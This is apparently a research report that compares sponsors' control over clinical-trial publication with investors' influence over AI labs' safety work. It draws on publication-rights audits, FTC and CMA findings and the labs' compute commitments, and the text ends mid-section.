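*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined trial protocols that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Companies were involved in 647 of the trials, and 456 of those protocols mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of the 456 (86%), the company could disapprove a manuscript or at least review it first. Only 39 protocols left the researchers free to publish, and the other 24 referred to separate documents.

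The 86% figure combines the power to review a paper with the power to disapprove it. Review lets a company correct a mistake or spot an invention it needs to patent, while disapproval lets it keep a bad result from being published. Kasenda and colleagues first counted the two powers separately, then merged them because the wording was so ambiguous. They cite a smaller Danish audit of 88 trials, which found that sponsors could have prevented publication of half.

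Readers of the published trials rarely learned about these terms. Of the 240 published trials with a restrictive protocol, 177 did not mention any agreement. Only 25 papers suggested that the researchers had been free to publish, but 18 of those trials had restrictive protocols.

The contracts are more than twenty years old, but a later audit found similar terms. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) examined documents on 42 trials approved in Denmark in 2012 and 2013, obtained through freedom of information requests. The company could review papers in 30 trials, delay them in 21 and require the researchers to follow its comments in 13. It could stop the trial for any reason in 23, and in eight it could look at the data while the trial was running. A company with both powers can end a trial when the results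 start to look bad. None of the consent forms for the 30 trials with publication constraints told patients about them.

| Trials | Approved | Protocols | With a constraint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, started by industry | 1994–95 | 44 | 40 (91%) | Paludan-Müller and colleagues |
| Denmark, started by industry | 2004 | 44 | 41 (93%) | Paludan-Müller and colleagues |
| Three countries, run by industry | 2000–03 | 417 | 383 (92%) | Kasenda and colleagues |
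| Three countries, run by academics with company support | 2000–03 | 39 | 10 (26%) | Kasenda and colleagues |
| Denmark, fully industry-sponsored | 2012–13 | 32 | 29 (91%) | Paludan-Müller and colleagues |
| Denmark, partly industry-sponsored | 2012–13 | 10 | 1 (10%) | Paludan-Müller and colleagues |

The figures for the three countries include only protocols that mentioned an agreement. If the 130 industry-run trials whose protocols didn't mention one had no constraints, the 92% would fall to 70%.

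Companies had much less control when they supplied only part of the money, or just the drug. Pfeffer and Salancik's account of dependence would predict this, since a researcher with other support can refuse a bad clause. But the trials also differ in kind. A company that runs a trial to get its drug approved has to answer to the regulator for the data, so it has a legitimate reason to want more control.

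### How often sponsors use their rights

Few studies have checked whether restrictive clauses lead to suppressed results. By April 2013, 61% of the trials with a restrictive protocol in Kasenda's sample had appeared in a journal, compared with 72% of those without constraints. This gap could easily be due to chance, because the unconstrained group had only 39 trials. The two groups also differed in more than their contracts, since academics ran most of the unconstrained trials.

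In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (2018), Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues took 200 recent company-funded trials from leading medical journals and surveyed each trial's main academic author. Of the 80 who answered, three said the company had delayed publication, and nine reported disagreements, which they generally described as minor. Sixty-seven were still working with the company or would do so again. One respondent's sponsor had opposed including a placebo group but agreed after the researchers insisted that they needed it to assess safety.

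These answers probably understate the problem. Every trial in the sample had already appeared in a top journal, so the survey could not include anyone whose results a company had kept from publication. Of the 200 authors, 165 had other financial ties to the funder, and 120 did not respond.

The survey does show that a company can influence a paper without a formal veto. Company employees were co-authors of 173 of the 200 papers, while academic authors took part in the data analysis for only 79. Eight respondents said their contract let the company comment on the paper but not approve it. In six of those eight trials, however, the authors included company employees, which Rasmussen and colleagues regard as an indirect right of approval. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche reported a similar pattern in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (2012). Sponsors could influence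 publication in 64 of 69 trials and had a co-author in 56, but the protocol clearly required their approval in only three. An investor whose engineers helped write an AI lab's safety reports could have similar influence, even without a contractual right to approve them.

Michelle Mello of the Harvard School of Public Health surveyed 107 US medical schools in 2004, and about 85% said they would reject a contract that let the company revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. Yet half would let the company write the article, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*. 82% of schools reported at least one dispute after signing a contract, and 17% reported one over access to data. Mello's team did not see the contracts, so the survey measures what administrators were willing to say they would accept. *Drug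 trial agreements called into question* (Croasdale, 2005) reports that most administrators also felt market pressure, including pressure to compromise on contract language.

### Disputes over unwelcome results

Some of the best evidence on how sponsors use these clauses comes from disputes that became public. In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare Synthroid, the leading thyroid drug, with three cheaper versions. By 1990 she had found that all four worked equally well. Her contract barred her from publishing without written consent from Boots, the maker of Synthroid. Boots attacked her methods. The medical journal *JAMA* accepted her paper, but she withdrew it in January 1995 because Boots had threatened legal action and the university would not defend her. A Boots scientist then published an analysis of her data that reached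 the opposite conclusion. Her own paper appeared in April 1997, after the press had reported the dispute. Drummond Rennie, an editor at *JAMA*, described the dispute in *Thyroid Storm* (1997).

Researchers at the same university had a better contract when they clashed with Immune Response, a company developing a vaccine for people with AIDS. Their trial found no benefit, and they refused to let the company add its own statistical analysis to the paper. The company withheld some of the data, demanded that they not publish and, in September 2000, began a $7 million legal action. The researchers published anyway. The case ended only after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed the researchers to publish.

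Dong's results came out about seven years late, while the vaccine results came out despite the company's objections. The contract was probably one reason for the difference, although the university also defended its researchers in the vaccine case, perhaps because of its experience with Dong. Even with a good clause in their contract, the vaccine researchers did not get all of the data and were still sued.

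Nancy Olivieri's case is closer to costly safety work because it involved a warning about harm. Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, led trials of the drug deferiprone for the Canadian company Apotex. In 1996 she became concerned that it was losing its effect in some patients, and she later concluded that it could damage the liver. One of her contracts required confidentiality for a year after the trial ended. When she prepared to warn her patients, Apotex stopped the trials and threatened to sue. She warned them anyway and published her findings in 1998.

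The University of Toronto hoped for a donation from Apotex for a new medical centre. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a university director helped Apotex lobby against new patent rules that could have put the donation at risk. Olivieri lost her position. Other scientists disputed her findings, and regulators in Europe and the United States later approved deferiprone for some patients. She could still have been right to warn her patients, given the evidence available at the time. The case also shows that a sponsor can pressure a researcher through her employer. A safety researcher at an AI lab could be in a similar position if her employer needed an investor's money, even without a contract between her and the investor.

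Coca-Cola's research agreements gave it similar powers. For *Always read the small print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) obtained 87,013 pages of documents through freedom of information requests, including five agreements with public institutions in the United States and Canada. Coca-Cola did not control the daily work, but it could review research before publication, and some agreements let it block publication until it had approved the researchers' final report. Steele and colleagues found no case in which it had stopped a paper. They also found that researchers had negotiated the removal of restrictive clauses.

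Coca-Cola told the BMJ (2019) that under its published approach to research funding it does "not have the right to prevent the publication of research results". Nutrition Insight's *Suppressing science?* reports that the company also pointed out that the documents concerned research from before 2016. Both accounts could be true if the company had changed its contracts. But a scientist who knows that a sponsor has a veto may avoid awkward questions even if the sponsor never uses it, and emails about finished papers would not show that.

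### When a company funded a whole department

Most of these contracts cover a single study, whereas an AI investor funds a whole organisation. A closer parallel is the agreement that Novartis, a Swiss drug and agriculture company, made in 1998 with the Department of Plant and Microbial Biology at the University of California, Berkeley. Novartis agreed to pay $25 million over five years. In return it got two of the five seats on the committee that distributed the money and the first right to negotiate licences for about a third of the department's discoveries, including some from publicly funded work. Critics feared that the department would shift its research towards the company's problems and become more secretive.

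Lawrence Busch and colleagues at Michigan State University reviewed the agreement at Berkeley's request and reported in 2004. They found little sign that it had redirected the department's research or seriously held up publication. It had also produced few of the commercial benefits its supporters expected. They still advised universities to avoid agreements that cover a whole department. They also concluded that the agreement had played a part in the university's decision to refuse tenure to Ignacio Chapela, an ecologist who had criticised it. He received tenure in 2005.

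The Berkeley review is evidence that a large funder with seats on a committee does not always change what researchers study. But it covers only one department for five years, and Novartis may have lost some interest after it moved its agricultural business into a new company, Syngenta, in 2000. Berkeley's professors also had secure jobs and could apply for public grants, two protections that safety researchers at an AI lab usually lack.

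### Disclosure

Nearly all the research on safeguards concerns disclosure. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (Graham et al., 2025) searched for studies of any policy meant to limit the influence of drug and device companies on research. It found 81 papers, almost all about rules that require authors to declare their financial ties, and little or no research on other remedies.

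Authors often fail to follow disclosure rules. In the median study, 33.4% of journal articles complied, although Graham and colleagues report a range from 1.4% to 100%. Comparing authors' statements with companies' payment records also gave mixed results. Among physicians who received at least $1 million from one maker of orthopaedic devices, 15% consistently named the company in their later papers. Coca-Cola's voluntary disclosure was also incomplete. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, compared the company's lists of researchers it funded with papers that acknowledged its money. The lists omitted 471 authors of 128 studies, according to *The physical activity and nutrition-related corporate social responsibility initiatives*, a paper on food companies in Canada.

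Better compliance with disclosure rules might not help much, because disclosures seem to have little effect on readers. Graham and colleagues describe a survey in which obstetricians said that doctors should trust a drug's claimed benefits less if the researcher had a conflict of interest. But in a randomised experiment, doctors from the same professional body did not trust such claims less when a conflict was declared. In another randomised trial, French general practitioners were as confident in a study's conclusions with a disclosure as without one. Disclosures also had no meaningful effect on how reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal rated manuscripts.

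These experiments test whether readers correct for bias, not whether researchers behave better when they know they must declare their funding, or whether disclosure helps others investigate. Much of the research that compares studies by sponsor would be impossible without funding statements.

The large investors in AI labs are already publicly known, so disclosing the terms of their agreements would be more informative than disclosing their names. Steele and colleagues suggest that journals require authors to attach their funding contracts, and the SPIRIT Statement, a standard for trial protocols, asks researchers to list any restrictions on publication. There is no good evidence on whether either measure reduces bias.

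### Guaranteed publication rights

In September 2001 about a dozen leading medical journals adopted a stricter rule. According to *Concerned Journals, Editors And ICMJE* (2007), they would refuse a study unless the responsible author signed a statement that he or she had access to the data, took full responsibility for the trial and controlled the decision to publish. This gave companies that wanted a paper in one of those journals a reason to give up their veto over publication.

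The journals' rule doesn't seem to have made constraints less common. Among trials that industry started in Denmark, 91% had a constraint before the rule and 93% had one three years after it. In 2012–13, 91% of fully industry-sponsored trials there had one. But the rule still allows companies to review papers or ask for a short delay, so they could have dropped their vetoes without affecting these percentages. This is hard to check because the early Danish audit did not break down the constraints in the same way as the later one.

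A right to publish is of little use to researchers who can't see the data. In 2002, a team at Duke University published a survey of 108 medical schools about their contracts. At the median school, only 1% of contracts for trials at several hospitals guaranteed the authors independent access to all the data, according to Duke Health. Most did guarantee access to the data from the researchers' own hospital. But each hospital may have too few patients to detect a rare side effect, so a company could let every researcher publish and still be the only one able to detect it.

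Nobody seems to have measured whether guaranteed rights make published results more accurate. The disputes suggest these rights help when a researcher and sponsor openly disagree, provided the university will pay to defend them. They don't help with studies the sponsor never funds.

Researchers with good alternatives can negotiate better terms, but a medical school may fear losing the work to a less demanding rival. Marcia Angell, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued in 2000 that uniform rules among the major medical schools would remove this fear. Similarly, an AI lab that insists on the right to publish unfavorable safety results might lose an investor to a competitor. A minimum standard for all labs would reduce that risk.

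An AI lab also differs from a university in that it may not want to publish. Dong and Olivieri wanted to publish results that their sponsors disliked. If a lab's managers and its investor both prefer not to publish, a contract guaranteeing the lab's right to do so has no effect. The right would have to belong to someone with a reason to use it, such as an outside tester or the lab's own safety researchers.

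### Pre-registration

The evidence for pre-registration is better. It lets others notice when a planned trial disappears or its main measure of success changes. The sponsorship effect that Oostrom measured was smaller after medical journals began to require pre-registration in 2005, and Turner and colleagues found more accurate reporting of unfavourable trials for newer antidepressants than for older ones. Both findings compare earlier trials with later ones, so other changes in those years, including new laws and greater public suspicion of drug companies, may explain some of the improvement.

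Christian Decker and Marco Ottaviani more directly compared trials registered in advance with those that were not in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (2023). They studied trials that companies had run before their drugs were approved, using results reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry. Scientists conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If nobody manipulates or hides results, about as many should fall just inside this threshold as just outside it. The number of results jumped just inside the threshold among trials that companies had not registered in advance, but not among pre-registered trials.

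The difference remained when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials from the same sponsor and allowed for features such as blinding. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because more honest companies register more of their trials. But a company could still choose to pre-register the trials it was most confident about. The test also detects only manipulation close to the threshold, so it would miss a sponsor that chose a weak comparison drug before registering the trial.

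Registration also depends on enforcement. US law has required companies and universities to report the results of many trials since 2007. Patel (2021) notes in *Clinical Trial Data Reporting* that they reported fewer than half of these on time and nearly a third not at all. Patel describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by withholding results whatever the others do, though all would gain if everyone reported. A company that reports a failed trial helps its rivals, and it loses little by withholding the results because the authorities rarely penalise anyone.

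An AI lab could register its safety tests in a similar way. Before testing a model, it would record which tests it planned to run, how many attempts the model would get and what score would delay the release. That would make it harder to run a test several times and publish the mildest result, or to raise the threshold after seeing the score. It would also leave a public record of any test the lab had planned and then dropped. But a lab could avoid embarrassment by registering only easy tests. Pre-registration mainly limits outcome bias, which distorts the results of a study, and much costly safety work is vulnerable to agenda bias, which affects what gets studied in the first place.

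### Independent bodies between funder and researcher

To remedy agenda bias, the funder must instead give up its power to choose projects. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each pay about half of its core budget. Its board is independent of both, one committee of scientists selects the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes them whichever side they favour.

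The institute's best-known test came when industry groups challenged two large American studies that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The institute chose a team led by the statistician Daniel Krewski to check the data and repeat the analyses. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, which supported stricter and more expensive pollution rules. An industry that pays for research through such a body can therefore end up funding findings it does not want. But this is a single prominent case, and there is no good comparison of the institute's results with those of similar studies funded directly by industry.

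BP was the only funder of the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, it promised $500 million over ten years for research on the spill's effects. BP and an alliance of the Gulf states each appointed half of the board of scientists that awarded the grants by competition. Researchers were free to publish, and some found that oil from the spill could damage the hearts of fish and make them swim more slowly. These findings were against BP's interests, but they don't show whether the scientists would have studied different questions with public money, and nobody has measured this.

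Both bodies limited the funder's ability to punish an unwelcome result. The car companies could not stop the Health Effects Institute's work on their own because the government provided the other half of its funding, and BP had committed its money for ten years. Legal separation without these protections may achieve little. The tobacco companies' centre for indoor-air research was also formally separate and used peer review, but tobacco executives sat on its board, and its peer-reviewed projects avoided second-hand smoke.

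Universities can also set up internal barriers, such as a committee on institutional conflicts or a strict separation between the people who manage investments and those who run research. Haarmann and colleagues reviewed 48 publications on conflicts of interest at hospitals, medical schools and similar institutions. Of these, 45 recommended remedies and 37 favoured policies and oversight by the institution itself, mostly in vague terms. Evidence that such policies work is limited, and few institutions have tried them. In a 2014 survey of the top 100 US research institutions, only 28 had a policy on institutional conflicts. Haarmann and colleagues also describe a short training course on the risks of corporate funding. Three months later, participants still felt better informed, but very few had taken any action.

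An independent body could pay for AI safety research that a lab or its investor would rather not fund. It would need funding committed for years and a board that the funder could not replace. It would also need guaranteed access to the lab's unreleased models, whereas air-pollution researchers can measure a city's air without their sponsors' help. A lab that could withdraw access could stop an unwelcome study without cutting the body's funding. Even with guaranteed access, the body could only publish its findings, and the lab would still decide when to release the model.

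## What AI investment agreements give the investor

AI labs and their investors keep most of their contracts secret. Researchers could study drug-trial contracts because ethics committees kept copies, but no similar archive exists for AI. Outsiders learn about the contracts from share filings, company announcements and two competition authorities that had the legal power to demand documents. These sources focus on competition or the value of shares, so they seldom mention safety. The effect of each contract term on costly safety work therefore has to be inferred from the incentives it creates.

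### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their partnership agreements and related documents. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions without pursuing a case against them. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) summarised it.

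The staff had to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out many details and often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term without saying which. They didn't judge whether anyone had broken the law. Their questions covered product releases, oversight rights and regular meetings between the companies. Safety was not one of the five topics they asked about, so its near absence from their findings is weak evidence that the contracts ignore it.

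At least one partnership let the cloud company's senior executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Neither right lets the cloud company block a decision, and the FTC staff noted that companies had used such rights to varying degrees. But advance notice could give an investor time to object to a delay, or to ask for more testing if it is worried about its own reputation.

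Several partnerships also restricted the lab's dealings with other cloud companies. In at least one, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before it was available on the partner's cloud, or reserve a substantially better model for its direct customers. One cloud company's "core ask" was to offer new models and updates at the same time as the lab. A term like this involves the investor in release planning, because its engineers have to prepare the model and its salespeople need a date. If the lab decides late to test for another month, it disrupts both companies' plans.

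The same term could hinder a cautious release. A lab might want to offer a risky model first to a few vetted customers on its own service, where it can watch for misuse. A strict version of the term would forbid that unless it included a safety exception, and the FTC staff mention none.

More than one partnership gave the cloud company a share of the lab's revenue. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month, of which the investor receives 20%. A two-month delay would cost the investor $400 million and the lab $1.6 billion, before any savings. The revenue share therefore gives the investor a direct reason to object to the delay, although it doesn't increase the total loss and it reduces the lab's portion. It also gives the investor less reason to worry about accidents than equity would, because the investor's payments depend on the lab's sales and not on any damages the lab may later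 have to pay.

In return for investment, the labs promised to buy computing from their investors, an arrangement FTC staff call "circular spending". By late 2024 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion. Google had invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company saw little risk in investing because if the lab failed, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. Such an investor would lose less from an accident that ruined the lab than the size of its investment suggests.

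Investors also learn a lot about the labs. One cloud company received weekly revenue trends and news about customers, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial information. Some investors got access to model designs and development methods, and at least one partnership placed employees of one company in the other's teams. One investor planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. An investor with weekly revenue figures would see almost immediately how much money a delay lost, but would have no comparable measure of how much risk it removed. Technical access could help safety if the investor ran its own tests, but the FTC staff describe investors using it mainly to improve their own products.

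Leaving a partner can be slow and expensive. Amazon's AI chips are available only through Amazon, and software written for them doesn't work with other chips. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and its public code suggests that the move was still under way 17 months later. Hold-up is likely under these conditions.

The partnerships help safety researchers. Some labs paid much less for computing than the discounted prices their investors advertised, so a fixed research budget would buy more experiments. Without a large cloud partner, a lab might have had no frontier model to study.

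### Material influence and control

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships to see whether any investor had gained enough control for the deal to count as a merger. UK law recognises three levels of control. An investor with a controlling interest has legal control. An investor with de facto control can determine the company's policy in practice. An investor with "material influence" can significantly affect that policy but not determine it. The law firm Macfarlanes describes material influence as the lowest level that can trigger a merger review.

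The CMA tests whether an investor has material influence over a company's policy, meaning how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial goals. It considers votes and board seats, and also whether a supply contract, a loan or a sales agreement makes the company dependent. An investor with no votes can therefore have material influence. The test doesn't directly measure influence over safety, so an investor that meets it could have a large say in where a lab sells its models but no say in how the lab tests them.

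The CMA can review a deal only if the target's UK turnover exceeds a set amount or the two companies together have more than 25% of the supply of some product or service. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic met neither condition, so the CMA closed the case in September 2024 without deciding whether Amazon had material influence. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Only the Google decision is evidence about an investor's power, and it dates from when Anthropic was much smaller and had promised to buy far less from Google than it has now.

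The third case took 15 months. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged. But the CMA hadn't investigated in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and the legal deadline had passed, so it could act only if Microsoft's influence had since grown into de facto control. It opened the case after Microsoft supported the return of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, following his dismissal in November 2023.

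The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had found new investors and made deals with other companies, and Microsoft pointed out that ChatGPT Enterprise competed with it for business customers. Microsoft had also reduced its control over OpenAI's computing in January 2025, six weeks before the decision. The case ended because Microsoft's influence had not risen to a higher legal category.

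Internal documents that the CMA read from both companies showed Microsoft using its position. Its control of computing had limited OpenAI's ability to sell products and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a joint project with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's, and the project did not go ahead. But Microsoft was apparently content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple. All the examples left unredacted in the published decision are commercial. That is consistent with investors using their power mainly for business advantage, but the CMA was looking for commercial influence and redacted many passages at the companies' request.

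OpenAI initially told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. At the time, it was arguing that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but Microsoft later admitted that it did. In September 2024 OpenAI changed its position. It described Microsoft's role in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its potential sources of influence. OpenAI may well have had the final say over its safety budget throughout, but its initial statement can't show whether fear of losing computing power or money affected its decisions.

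### From exclusivity to other clouds

The CMA's decision gives the main terms between OpenAI and Microsoft up to January 2025. The later terms in the table come from the companies' announcements.

| Date | Computing | Sales and technology | Investment and board rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft is the only cloud supplier | Only Microsoft may sell technology from the partnership | $1 billion; right to appoint a director, never used |
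| March 2021 | Microsoft remains the only supplier | OpenAI may also sell some of it | Further investment, amount removed; director right continues |
| January 2023 | Microsoft builds supercomputers that OpenAI must pay for | Both may sell, with restrictions, and share revenue | $10 billion; no director right |
| January 2025 | Microsoft may match other offers for new capacity | OpenAI's service for software developers stays on Microsoft's cloud | No new investment announced |
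| October 2025 | Right to match offers ends; OpenAI commits to buy a further $250 billion | Service for developers stays on Microsoft's cloud | Stake becomes about 27% of the restructured company |
| April 2026 | Purchase commitment continues | OpenAI may sell its products on other clouds | No new investment announced |

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing before it gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In January 2025 it also let OpenAI build extra computing capacity, mainly for research and training. This may have helped safety researchers, whose experiments had until then competed with OpenAI's products for chips from a single supplier. But the terms did not reserve any of the new capacity for safety, so OpenAI could have used all of it to train larger models.

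The technology licence may matter more for safety than the supply terms. From 2023, Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI kept its own rights, and the licence had some exceptions, including one for artificial general intelligence. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". If OpenAI had held back a product as unsafe, Microsoft might have been able to release something similar. The contract's restrictions on how each company could sell the technology may have prevented this, but most of them are secret.

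OpenAI still depends on Microsoft, even though their arrangement is no longer exclusive. Microsoft booked $10 billion from OpenAI in the three months to September 2026, after OpenAI had gained the right to use and sell through other clouds. OpenAI can now take new business elsewhere, but it still has to pay for what it has already ordered.

### Money paid in stages

An investor can keep some influence after signing a deal by paying in instalments and attaching conditions to the later ones. SoftBank announced in March 2025 that it would invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including $10 billion that it hoped to pass on to other investors. If OpenAI didn't complete its planned restructuring by the end of the year, the total would fall to $20 billion. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October.

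SoftBank's condition is unusually clear evidence that an investor wanted a change in how a lab was governed. According to the CMA, OpenAI had already announced in December 2024 that it intended to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation so that it could raise money on more conventional terms. The condition made it very expensive to abandon or delay this plan, because up to $20 billion depended on finishing within nine months. Officials and OpenAI's board were still considering how much power the nonprofit should keep, so the condition put time pressure on decisions about who would oversee the company. It did not concern any particular safety test.

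Amazon's February 2026 agreement to invest $50 billion in OpenAI provided $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once OpenAI met conditions that the announcement did not specify. Amazon has since paid the full amount. Its April 2026 agreement with Anthropic provided $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached agreed milestones, according to AllMind. *Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic's IPO* (Liyanage, 2026) reports that Alphabet's commitment of up to $40 billion to Anthropic also depended on performance milestones.

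If the milestones measure revenue or computing use, they would draw effort away from safety work, like the bonuses in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The effect would be strongest when a lab is just short of a target. Suppose a lab receives $5 billion if its yearly revenue passes a target by 31 December. A lab far above or far below the target can delay a model without affecting the payment, but a lab just short of it could lose the payment by testing for two more weeks.

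If the lab didn't receive the $5 billion, it would keep the shares it would have given in exchange, so its loss would be any worse terms it had to accept from another investor. That loss could be large for a young lab with little cash and few offers, but it is probably small for Anthropic, which now has plenty of cash.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic now buys far more from its investors than they invest in it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in the month Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Sean reports that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon was $110 billion by November. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure.

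Anthropic's commitments to Google, Amazon and SpaceX average about $42.5 billion a year, compared with the $47 billion in annualized revenue it reported in May 2026. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that the Google commitment averages about $16.5 billion a year. The Amazon commitment adds about $11 billion a year if spread over ten years. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX, whose own AI models compete with Claude, $1.25 billion a month through 2029, or $15 billion a year. The payments will rise as the suppliers deliver more capacity, and Anthropic expects its revenue to rise too.

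Anthropic could afford to delay one model by two months. It would owe the three suppliers about $7 billion during that time at the average rate, a small fraction of its cash, and it would keep earning money from its existing models.

Anthropic's compute commitments discourage lasting restraint more than a single delay, because several years of slower growth would be much harder to afford. If Anthropic tested every new model for longer, or refused a large group of customers, its revenue could fall behind its commitments year after year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must keep paying its suppliers.

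Minimum payments also move the cost of a delay from the supplier to the lab. They give Google's cloud business less reason to complain about a postponed release and Anthropic more reason to hurry, even if nobody asks it to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would still lose some of their marketplace fees if a new model came out late.

Amazon has much more at stake as an owner of Anthropic than as a supplier. Its shares and convertible notes in Anthropic were worth $238.7 billion on its books at the end of September 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If an accident reduced that value by 5%, Amazon would lose about $12 billion, more than an average year of Anthropic's minimum cloud payments. That gives Amazon a strong reason to want Anthropic to avoid accidents. But investors might also mark down Anthropic's shares if it fell behind its rivals, so a large stake doesn't necessarily make Amazon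 patient.

### Safety in the published terms

The few public references to safety are vague. When Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, a spokesperson told reporters that the companies would hold regular meetings to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's most advanced future models, with what the companies called appropriate safety guardrails, but they didn't explain what these were or who would enforce them.

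The published terms don't give any investor the right to order, shorten or block a safety test. They also don't protect a lab from losing money or computing capacity if it delays a model for safety reasons. The parts that remain secret could contain either kind of term.

Outsiders can learn from share filings roughly how much Anthropic owes each supplier, but not whether delaying a model for safety would breach a sales agreement or cost Anthropic a milestone payment. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November prospectus with its partners' filings from 2026 and counted 18 supply, investment or hosting relationships. Both sides named each other in only four. Alphabet refers to Anthropic only as "a private company". Anthropic's list of principal shareholders covers only voting shares, so it omits the large non-voting stakes of Amazon and Google.

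## Measured safety research at AI labs with different owners

The published contract terms contain little about safety, but researchers have studied the labs' safety work directly by counting safety papers, tracing who paid for them and grading labs' practices. If dominant investors discourage costly safety work, OpenAI and Anthropic might do less of it than labs with no dominant outside investor, such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

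### Which safety problems companies study

Companies and universities tend to study different parts of AI safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. The researchers found most of the papers by searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a public research database, for terms such as "language model". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They didn't do the same for Meta, so its count is probably too low.

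They picked out the safety papers in two steps. A search for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing" roughly halved the sample. An OpenAI language model then screened the titles and abstracts of the remaining papers, which left 1,178 on safety or reliability. The model sorted each of these into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or ethics and bias. Papers with authors from several institutions were credited to each institution in proportion to its number of authors.

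Companies increasingly wrote about alignment and testing models before release, and paid less attention to bias. Safety as a whole made up 16% of their papers, compared with 12% of the universities', but companies published less on what happens once people are using AI products. Strauss and colleagues searched all the papers for eight subjects of this kind, which appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table shows five of the eight.

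| Subject | Universities (3,578 papers) | Companies (1,527 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to false statements and coding errors, faults that put customers off. This fits the idea that commercial interest guides their choices, though the numbers are small. The search also returned any paper that mentioned, for example, hospitals or marketing, whether or not it was about safety. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research.

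Specialisation could explain some of the difference. Universities have medical schools, so they would write more about medicine even if no company avoided the subject. Companies have unreleased models and many chips, which are useful for alignment research. But companies also have records of how millions of people use their products, so they should be better able than universities to study harm after release.

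Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, including the fear of lawsuits. They also blame the common belief in AI safety research that the main danger comes from the model itself rather than from how people use it. Founders who hold that belief would favour alignment research regardless of who their investors were.

The company averages are weak evidence about dominant investors because Google, including DeepMind, wrote 63% of the company papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic together wrote 8%. The alignment category also combines costly safety work with work that makes a model more helpful to customers.

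### Research that large technology companies pay for

Technology companies also fund research outside their own labs. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements, which are more direct evidence of funding than an author's employer, but this method misses any funder not named there. The share of papers with company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

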